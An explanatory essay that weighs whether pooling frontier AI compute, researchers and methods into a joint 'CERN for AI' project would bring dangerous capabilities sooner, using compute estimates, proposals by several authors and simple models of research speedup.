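# Would pooling the world's frontier AI resources bring dangerous capabilities sooner?

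## What a joint frontier AI project is and why it might speed things up

A joint frontier project is a single organisation, run by several states or companies, that would build the most capable AI systems in place of the separate developers who now compete to build them. No such organisation exists yet. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954 for research too expensive for any single country. Supporters hope that one project with no close rival could take its time over safety. The worry is that a project with everyone's chips and researchers may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the separate developers would have.

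### The basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the developers who build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It advances mainly through increases in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, at about 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, a rise of more than ten-thousandfold in four years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A training run with ten times the FLOP of a reference model and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

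Either input can advance frontier AI without the other. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a treaty that caps training compute and points out that even a cap below today's usual level would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained within it.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would handle most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have shortened quickly since then and that many people now expect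 AGI within a decade. Pooling resources would "shorten timelines" if it made AI reach one of these levels sooner.

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get there first. Its strength depends largely on the lead, which is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A developer with that lead can spend three months testing a worrying model and still be ahead, which a developer with a two-week lead can't do. Rendall and colleagues fear that a contest between the two countries would weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. They include loss of human control over AI among the possible results, along with the older dangers of being overtaken and of war.

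### Five proposals under one label

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The GCSP finds the idea still ambiguous. Some people who use the phrase want to pool resources for training frontier models, some want useful applications, and others want basic research on safety. Whether the worry about speed applies depends on which of these goals a project pursues.

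The most ambitious version is a single developer for the whole world. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described a megaproject that would move frontier training runs into one facility, alongside an international inspectorate. Others would keep the inspectorate but drop the facility. In late 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage described a similar project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. In his version, many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort, which might be spread over several sites and would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. He would start with a small coalition and hopes that every country, including China, would eventually join.

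An allied partnership includes only countries from one bloc. The philosopher William MacAskill set out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other founders would be close allies and countries that matter to the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. Forethought says that international projects meant to manage AI risk generally require all frontier development to happen inside them.

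A joint project could also be national. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a plan defeats itself, because if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finishes. A national project could merge a country's developers, with whatever acceleration follows, and so end the race among them, but the international race would continue and might get worse.

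Other proposals aim to help a region or group of countries catch up. *CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that Europe lags behind the United States and China, and proposes shared computing infrastructure so that Europe can build its own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a wider group of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. By its figures, the United States held computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in October 2025, China 231,000, and the G7 countries other than the United States 79,000.

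So pooling everything in those six countries would yield about 7% of the American total. Each member would gain a great deal, but none is at the frontier now, so their combined effort would bring forward the world's first dangerous AI only if it overtook the leaders. If the project succeeded, the American and Chinese developers would have one more rival, which might increase race pressure. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that developers would compete for scarce researchers by behaving responsibly. Either way, the worry about a merged giant hardly applies here.

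It has almost none on the last type, an institute that does only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" for this research and a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to cutting-edge systems. Chatham House has also asked whether CERN's example could help countries govern AI together. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also classes networks such as ICAIN, launched by Switzerland, as "CERN for AI", although ICAIN shares computing power, data and talent among partners around the world and does not merge any leading developers.

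### The objection, premise by premise

Against the projects that do merge leading developers, the objection runs as follows.

1. A project that merges the leading developers has more chips, researchers and know-how than any one of them had.
2. Other things equal, a developer with more of these reaches any given level of capability sooner.
3. So the merged project would reach dangerous capabilities earlier than the separate developers would have.
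4. Earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research, and less time for governments and the public to prepare.
5. The harm from the lost time may exceed the good done by ending the race.
6. So pooling may leave the world less safe than the race it was meant to end.

Brundage observes that each frontier company has much less than half of the relevant compute, so any merger of several would have more compute than its largest member. He also notes that companies are fairly often surprised by what their competitors publish, which suggests that their private insights only partly overlap and that each would learn something if they pooled them.

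But a joint project that is bigger than any of its members would not necessarily advance faster than they would separately. Before a merger, the frontier moves at the pace of the fastest developer, which also learns from the others. The merger itself adds no computing power or researchers, so any acceleration has to come from reorganizing the existing ones. For example, four equal developers that each train their own flagship model could instead train one together with four times the compute, and stop running the same experiments four times over. This gain is real but bounded, and Brundage himself cautions that capabilities may increase by a smaller factor than compute does.

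A joint project could also speed things up by bringing in new money. MacAskill's proposed project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly because governments can commit to buying chips years ahead, commission power plants and waive zoning rules. A merger makes this extra spending easier but does not require it, so someone who objects to the resulting acceleration could support a merger with a fixed budget.

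The "other things equal" assumption also matters a lot, and it would not hold. The race is one reason developers move fast, and the merger is supposed to remove it. Large public projects can also be slow. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson begin with the idea that combining all Western compute would speed up American development, then list what might cancel the effect: more bureaucracy, less innovation with fewer projects, and Chinese attempts to slow the work, for example by blockading Taiwan. They do not claim to know what the overall effect would be. They also suspect that China would respond by centralising its own developers, in which case AI development could speed up without giving the West a larger lead.

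The claim about lost time depends on when safety work is worth most. If patient research before dangerous systems exist matters most, then every year by which those systems come sooner is a year lost. Hadshar and Davidson think safety and governance work is particularly valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI. On that view, it could be worth giving up a year beforehand to gain an extra year in that interval. The world would be worse off if the extra year never came, so the objection's last step depends on how likely that is.

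Much of the support for the objection comes from people who favour pooling. Brundage expects capability progress to pick up once his project starts combining resources for that purpose, and thinks it probably should if the safety and security work is going smoothly by then. MacAskill says his larger training runs "would accelerate AI development", and he would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for developers having more control, including the ability to stop and start. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively lean against centralising, but mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. They also think going faster could help in one way, since a larger American lead might leave less reason to race later. So the disagreement is mostly about the harms and possible benefits of acceleration.

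### Three quantities that the debate runs together

"Speeding up AI" can mean at least three things, and people on opposite sides of this debate are often talking about different ones.

We can distinguish three quantities. The first is the date when danger begins, when AI first becomes capable enough that a mistake or a theft could be catastrophic. The second is the speed of progress after that date. The third is the time spent in the dangerous period before AI reaches some later level, such as superintelligence. We can conveniently define this period as the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI software work and AI that surpasses the best human experts in all fields.

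Speed and time spent sound like the same quantity upside down, but they come apart as soon as a developer can stop. If *L* is the amount of progress that separates the two levels, *v* the speed while work is going on, and *P* the total length of any pauses, then the time spent is

*T* = *L*/*v* + *P*.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how pauses matter. Separate developers, racing without a pause, would enter the dangerous stretch in January 2030 and take twelve months to cross it. A merged project would enter it in January 2029 and work twice as fast, so the crossing would take only six months of work. If the project also paused for a total of twelve months to test its systems and fix the problems it found, it would leave the stretch in mid-2030, after eighteen months, six more than the separate developers would take. Without the pauses, it would finish by July 2029, six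 months before the separate developers would have entered the stretch. The world would then have a year less before the dangerous stretch and six months less during it.

The objection is strongest when it concerns how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. The usual defence concerns how much time there is to deal with them. Brundage wants a project far enough ahead to have "breathing room", and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI improves AI) could be hugely valuable. A joint project could both bring danger sooner and allow more time to handle it. A compute cap like the one Finke considers would mainly affect the speed of progress, and would also slow the approach to danger if it took effect early enough.

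A longer wait isn't necessarily safer, because each extra month gives spies more time to steal the model and outsiders more time to catch up. Brundage concedes that the number and competence of developers outside the project may limit how long it could safely wait.

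## Combining the chips: how far ahead a merged project would jump

Pooling could bring dangerous capabilities sooner in several ways, and the effect of combining chips is the easiest to quantify. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a July 2025 study from the research group Epoch AI, considers a US government-led project that takes over private computing resources and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. It estimates that merging the chips alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year. With the spending as well, the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

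### Epoch AI's national project, step by step

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA took 0.8% in the Apollo years, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends the Apollo amount every year for three years, with four-fifths going on hardware. An H100 chip provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they assume that each later year's chips give 30% more for the money. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit kind:

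0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10^11 dollars) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

They made a second estimate from chip sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year, enough for the equivalent of 27 million H100s in total. Running these for 100 days would give about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The headline figure lies between this and the first estimate. The largest known training run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, used about one five-hundredth as much.

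The two estimates are close because an Apollo-sized budget is roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's chips, so the second estimate includes no new public money. Companies divide their chips among experiments, customers and several models, whereas this project would use its entire fleet on one model for 100 days. For their one-year figure, which covers merging alone, Berg and Ho instead hold constant the ratio between a developer's total chips and its largest run.

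Electricity could limit a merged project. Berg and Ho consider the hardest case, in which the whole training run happens at one site, and calculate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. But American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct equipment to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Berg and Ho conclude that for a while the supply of chips would limit the project more than power would.

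Berg and Ho are less sure about "derisking" runs, the smaller training runs that show a developer what breaks at a new scale before it commits all its chips. These runs have to happen one after another, so extra chips don't remove the wait. They suggest that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected, but they don't reduce their forecast to account for it. Going from Grok 3 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in steps of at most tenfold would take three runs. At 100 days each, that is ten months of training, not counting time to study the results. The forecast also assumes ample political support and no war over Taiwan, although fear of such a war is one of the more likely reasons a government would start the project.

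### From a multiple of compute to months

The one-year figure depends on two numbers. One is *k*, the multiple by which the merger raises the leading developer's compute. The other is *g*, the multiple by which that compute grows each year anyway. Without a merger, the leader would have *g*^*t* times its present compute after *t* years. It would reach the merged project's starting level when *g*^*t* = *k*, so

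time saved = ln *k* / ln *g*.

With *k* = 4.5 and *g* = 4, this is 1.50 / 1.39, or about 1.1 years.

The formula also helps to explain the second year in Berg and Ho's forecast. Fourfold growth each year for two years is a factor of sixteen. Merging provides a factor of 4.5, and the remaining factor of about 3.6 has to come mostly from using all the chips for a single run. A separate developer could do the same with its own chips if it were willing to stop its experiments and turn away its customers for 100 days.

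So far *g* covers only chips. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, and they would have kept improving without a merger, so the leader would have reached the merged project's level sooner on its own. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms, all roughly three- to fourfold. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow 12- to 16-fold a year, and a merger with *k* = 4.5 saves about seven months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold and the merger saves a little under six months.

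Progress may now be faster still. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If effective compute now doubles in half the time, the six-month jump becomes a three-month one. The merged project would still gain the same amount of capability, and the jump would equal fewer months only because everyone else is advancing faster.

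### Who has the chips

Berg and Ho's multiple of 4 to 5 can be compared with a count of the chips each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American developers with the most compute and includes chips they rent. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 chips. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so the estimates rely on proxies such as electrical capacity and spending, and they involve some guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The last column divides each median by 16 million, which is the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) for all AI chips in operation worldwide at the time.

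| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The five developers together had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, so *k* is 3.5, somewhat less than Berg and Ho assumed. If Google DeepMind's true total is at the top of its estimated range, it was the leader, and *k* falls to 2.8. Because *k* is the inverse of the leader's share of the pooled chips, a merger adds less when one developer already dominates.

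Bringing in China changes surprisingly little. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the Chinese share was around one million. Adding all of it to the American merger, including chips that have nothing to do with frontier AI, raises *k* from 3.5 to 4.1. (The national totals from Abecassis and colleagues must leave out most American chips, since they put the whole United States well below OpenAI alone. But even on their ratio of Chinese to American chips, *k* would reach only about 4.3.)

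| Merger | *k* | Months saved, chips alone (*g* = 4) | Months saved, with sixfold algorithmic progress (*g* = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's American project | 4.5 | 13 | 5.7 |
| The five American developers | 3.5 | 11 | 4.7 |
| The same five and all Chinese-owned chips | 4.1 | 12 | 5.3 |
| Every AI chip operating in the world | 9.2 | 19 | 8.4 |

Counting only chips, a world merger would reach the same capabilities only about a month earlier than an American one. Someone who would accept the American merger but fears that including China would speed things up too much therefore needs a reason other than Chinese hardware. The last row is an upper limit that no one proposes to reach. Reaching it would mean taking the chips now used to recommend videos, run other companies' models and serve ordinary cloud customers.

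In all these rows, the joint project is assumed to divide its chips between research and customers as the separate developers did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving users. It puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and development and roughly $2.7 billion for serving customers, a research share of 60%.

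A project that shut down its products and moved every chip to research would roughly double its research compute, from 3.5 to 7 times OpenAI's. If compute grows fourfold a year, a sevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 17 months. A government could afford to shut down the products more easily than a company that depends on the revenue from them.

The joint project could instead avoid the jump by spending only 14% of the five developers' combined compute on making models more capable, and the rest on safety research and users. That 14% is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, the same amount as the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research. Outsiders would need to see the split to know which choice the project had made. Anthropic has begun to publish its own split in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

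### Why the jump happens only once

Because a merger creates no chips, it raises the leading project's compute only once, when it takes effect. After that, growth in its compute depends on how many chips the world can make and how many of those the project can get.

The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI could outpace the world because it started with a small share and took chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If it started with 11% of the world's compute and quadrupled its own every year while the world's supply tripled, it would have all of it in nearly eight years. A merged project starting with 38% would reach that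 limit in a little over three.

Suppose the merged project grew only as fast as the world's chip supply from the first day, threefold a year, and that OpenAI would have kept up its fourfold annual growth if left alone. The project's advantage over an independent OpenAI would shrink from 3.5 times to 2.6 after one year and 2 after two, and would disappear after a little more than four years. By then OpenAI alone would have had 38% of the world's chips. On these assumptions, the merger brings forward a concentration of compute that the market would have produced anyway.

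Developers are already pooling some chips through commercial deals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If one developer held half of the American frontier's chips, merging with the rest would only double its compute, which it would do on its own in six months if its compute grew fourfold a year.

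### How much new money could add

A joint project might also buy chips that no one would otherwise have made. When Berg and Ho wrote, Apollo's 0.8% of GDP still looked exceptional, but private spending on AI has since far exceeded that. Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of American GDP, or nearly four times the Apollo share. An extra $244 billion a year would raise that total by a quarter. Even if the world's chip stock eventually rose by a quarter too, the gain would equal about two months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

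Chip supply has also grown faster than the 2025 forecast. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, counting chips sold but not yet installed. If their stock has since grown 2.6-fold a year, it passed Berg and Ho's 27 million in autumn 2026, more than a year earlier than forecast and without a national project.

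Public money could still matter a great deal to the project, because most of that trillion dollars doesn't go to frontier developers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to about $40 billion a year. A government that gave $244 billion a year to a project containing both would multiply their combined budget by more than three and a half. But factories can't increase their output that quickly, and by late May 2026 the price of an hour of chip time had already risen about 30% that year. In the short run, much of the new money would go to outbidding other users for chips, which could move the project ahead by at most 19 months, as the last row of the table shows.

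A government could do more over several years. MacAskill hopes for training runs three to ten times larger. By the formula, these would equal 9.5 to 20 months of progress if compute grows fourfold a year, or four to nine months if algorithms also improve sixfold a year. But the starting point is already very high. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed the rest of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

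### Training one model in many places

The pooled chips would be spread across data centres around the country or the world. A project could use the full jump in computing power for a single training run only if all the chips could work on one model.

Berg and Ho's single-site run now looks harder than they thought. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, a fleet made up entirely of 2027 chips would need about 15 gigawatts, still twice their figure of 7.4. OpenAI forecast that its own capacity would reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so a national project could probably find this much electricity, but bringing it all to one site would be harder.

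Berg and Ho note that splitting the run across sites gets around the power problem, but they don't examine its drawbacks. During ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then have to combine their results before the next step so that they all continue with the same model.

This exchange is fast inside a data centre, but between distant data centres it can take as long as the calculation. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a site has two terabytes to send, which takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle 44% of the time. Engineers can compress the updates, overlap the exchange with the next calculation or let each site take many steps before it synchronises. But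 when sites synchronise less often, their copies of the model diverge, and the model may learn less from each operation.

A merged fleet would also contain different kinds of chips. Anthropic alone uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and software written for one kind has to be adapted to run on another. The formula treats all chips as interchangeable from the first day, so its answer is too high for a single giant training run.

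Much of the other work can be spread across distant sites with little loss. A thousand small experiments can run on a thousand separate clusters that share only their results. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its score, remote sites can run the attempts and need only an occasional copy of the updated model. Distance therefore matters much more if progress requires one enormous run than if it comes from many smaller ones.

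### Frontier models from small training runs

Frontier progress now seems to come largely from smaller training runs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about how developers could measure, and so limit, the pace of progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan attributes this to algorithms improving so fast that they have driven most of the growth in capabilities. He also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

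backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. "Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and takes 3 × 10^26 as a plausible figure for one of them. Even that is less than a six-hundredth of the run that Berg and Ho thought a national project could complete by the end of 2027. The world's chip supply has exceeded their forecast, but at least one leading developer has stayed at the frontier without runs of that size.

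Anthropic also had enough chips for a bigger run. Berg and Ho's conversion assumes that 27 million H100-equivalents produce 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 900,000 chip-days. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that in less than a day. Colossus 1 could do it in three days on a single site, so a model of this size doesn't require linking distant data centres.

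This weakens the simplest version of the objection, that four developers who pooled their chips would promptly train a model four times as large. Each could already train a much larger model than 10^26 operations allow, and would have done so if that were the best use of its chips. Being able to do an even larger training run would therefore add little.

A developer with only 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months if it had Anthropic's methods. Merging the largest fleets would leave many clusters of that size outside the joint project. backslashN worries that agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters could fail because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Unless the joint project kept its methods secret, it would have less time before outsiders caught up than supporters of pooling hope.

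Pooling the chips could still be dangerous despite Kaplan's finding. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large-scale research as mostly a matter of how many experiments a developer can run, and how quickly. If better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need chips, a merged project could discover algorithms faster without training a larger model.

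In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, if a merger gave the leading developer's researchers 3.5 times as much compute and changed nothing else, they would make progress about 1.8 times as fast (3.5^0.45). The paper responds to METR, which attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive staff, and that accounting for this brings AI's own share below half.

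Unlike the jump, this would speed up progress and keep saving time for as long as it lasted. The speedup would probably be smaller than 1.8, however. Returns to research effort diminish as the easier ideas run out, and the comparison is with one developer working alone, whereas each of the five already learns from the others' published models and papers. The leader's researchers would also be getting compute that other researchers were already using to look for better algorithms, so the frontier as a whole would gain only to the extent that researchers had been repeating each other's experiments or that the pooled team would choose better ones.

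## Combining researchers, methods and data

A merger would also combine the developers' staff, unpublished methods and training data, which are harder to count than chips. Sharing what each developer had kept secret would give the joint project a one-time gain of perhaps a few months. After that, it would improve its algorithms faster than any single developer, but far less than four or five times faster, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and developers already learn a lot from each other. The merger could even slow research down if it led everyone to pursue the same approach.

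### Secret methods and private data

Every frontier developer knows things it hasn't published, such as how to filter training text, which settings keep a large run stable and which promising ideas failed. A merger would give all the staff access to this knowledge on the first day. The value of sharing it depends on how long it would normally stay secret.

Suppose four equal developers find different improvements at the same rate, and each finding takes six months to reach the other three. Each developer is then missing the others' last six months of work, which is three-quarters of what the four found in that time. Getting that work immediately would move its methods forward by four and a half months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more compute for the other half.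 On that assumption, the project would reach a given capability a little over two months sooner. This gain would come only once, and it would be smaller if some of the findings were different solutions to the same problem.

Pooling data would bring a one-time gain and a continuing one. Much training text comes from the public web, so every developer already has it. Developers differ more in their licensed archives, their records of users' conversations and the practice tasks they have built for reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better filtering of the initial training text gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep producing data for later training, perhaps with AI designing the tasks. A joint project would gain once from combining the archives, and would keep saving money and effort by building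 each new set of tasks once instead of several times. However, if it shut down its products to free their chips, it would stop collecting new conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make pooled data about as valuable as pooled methods. They also cite an analysis that found most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck. In the forecasting model from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), data improves in step with algorithms, although one of its authors suspects that data shortages will delay progress a little. A merger would help more if those shortages were severe.

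### Why four times the research is not four times the progress

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the pace of progress to the effort that goes into it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the standard one for AI:

rate of improvement = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes how well research done at the same time adds up. Doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

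Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why λ should be below 1. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Some research steps also have to wait for earlier ones, so a larger team can't do everything at once.

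If four equal developers merge and the exponent on research effort is 0.5, the merged project has four times the research effort of each developer. Since 4^0.5 = 2, it improves its algorithms twice as fast as one of them working alone.

That speedup would fade, because the project would use up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose research effort was tripling every year before the merger, roughly the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, and kept tripling afterwards. If progress had been steady until the merger, then under the formula the project's methods would be about eight months ahead of the lone developer's after one year and eleven months ahead after two. The gap would never exceed fifteen months. λ affects how quickly the project builds up this head start, but the head start's final size depends only on how much the merger multiplies research effort and how fast that effort was growing anyway.

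### What developers already learn from each other

The right comparison, though, is with a developer that already receives some share *s* of what the other three add, through their papers, their products and the staff it hires from them. Its pace, relative to a truly isolated developer, is

1 + *s* × (4^λ − 1).

With λ at 0.5 and *s* at one half, this comes to 1.5. The merged project moves at 2, so it is only a third faster. Under the same growth assumptions, it would be three months ahead after one year and a little over four after two, and the gap would level off at about six. This lead partly overlaps with the jump from opening the files, so adding the two would count some of the gain twice. If everything spread immediately, *s* would be 1 and the merger would add nothing except what it saved through better coordination.

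One half is only an illustration, and the evidence on how quickly methods spread is indirect. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its training method. That took only four months, but o1 was a famous success that every competitor was trying to match. Chinese developers are also only seven months behind American ones despite having far fewer chips, and they could hardly stay that close if American methods remained secret for years.

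On the other hand, Brundage's remark that companies are often surprised by what their competitors publish suggests that a lot stays hidden. Failures probably spread least, because a new product shows rivals that something works but not what its developer tried and gave up on. Rivals may then try the same things again. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns of a similar problem in chip research, where separate groups risk rediscovering the same innovations.

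Suppose there are 1,000 promising experiments and four developers each pick 100 at random, without knowing what the others picked. Together they will try about 344, so only 14% of the 400 runs will be repeats. But if they all agree on the best 200 and each picks 100 of those at random, they will cover about 188, and more than half of the runs will be repeats. A joint project could test all 200 with half the compute and spend the rest on other ideas. This saving would continue for as long as the separate developers would have kept duplicating each other's work.

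Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Some of the duplication between developers' experiments is useful, however, because a second developer may find that the first made a mistake.

### Estimates of the exponent

The speedup depends on λ, and most published values are guesses. Forethought uses 0.6 and admits in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the number. At 0.6, four merged developers would progress 2.3 times as fast as one working alone.

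The same paper includes a simpler calculation in which overlap reduces only what extra researchers contribute, while extra chips keep their full value. Researchers and chips each have a weight of one half, so the exponent for increasing both together is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8. The merged project would then be three times as fast. The estimated speedup therefore depends a good deal on whether additional experiments overlap as much as additional people do.

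| Exponent | Four merged developers compared with one isolated developer | Compared with a developer that already gets half of what the others add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The right-hand column varies much less than the middle one. If developers do get half of each other's findings, the merged project would be only 1.6 times as fast even with no overlap.

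We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from past growth, not λ itself. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes the ratio 1. That would fit if both numbers were 1, meaning that research doesn't overlap and ideas get harder to find quickly. It would also fit if both were 0.5, meaning that research overlaps a lot and ideas get harder to find more slowly. Merging four isolated developers would at first quadruple the pace in the first case but only double it in the second. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the returns to AI efficiency is also a ratio of this kind, not an estimate of λ itself.

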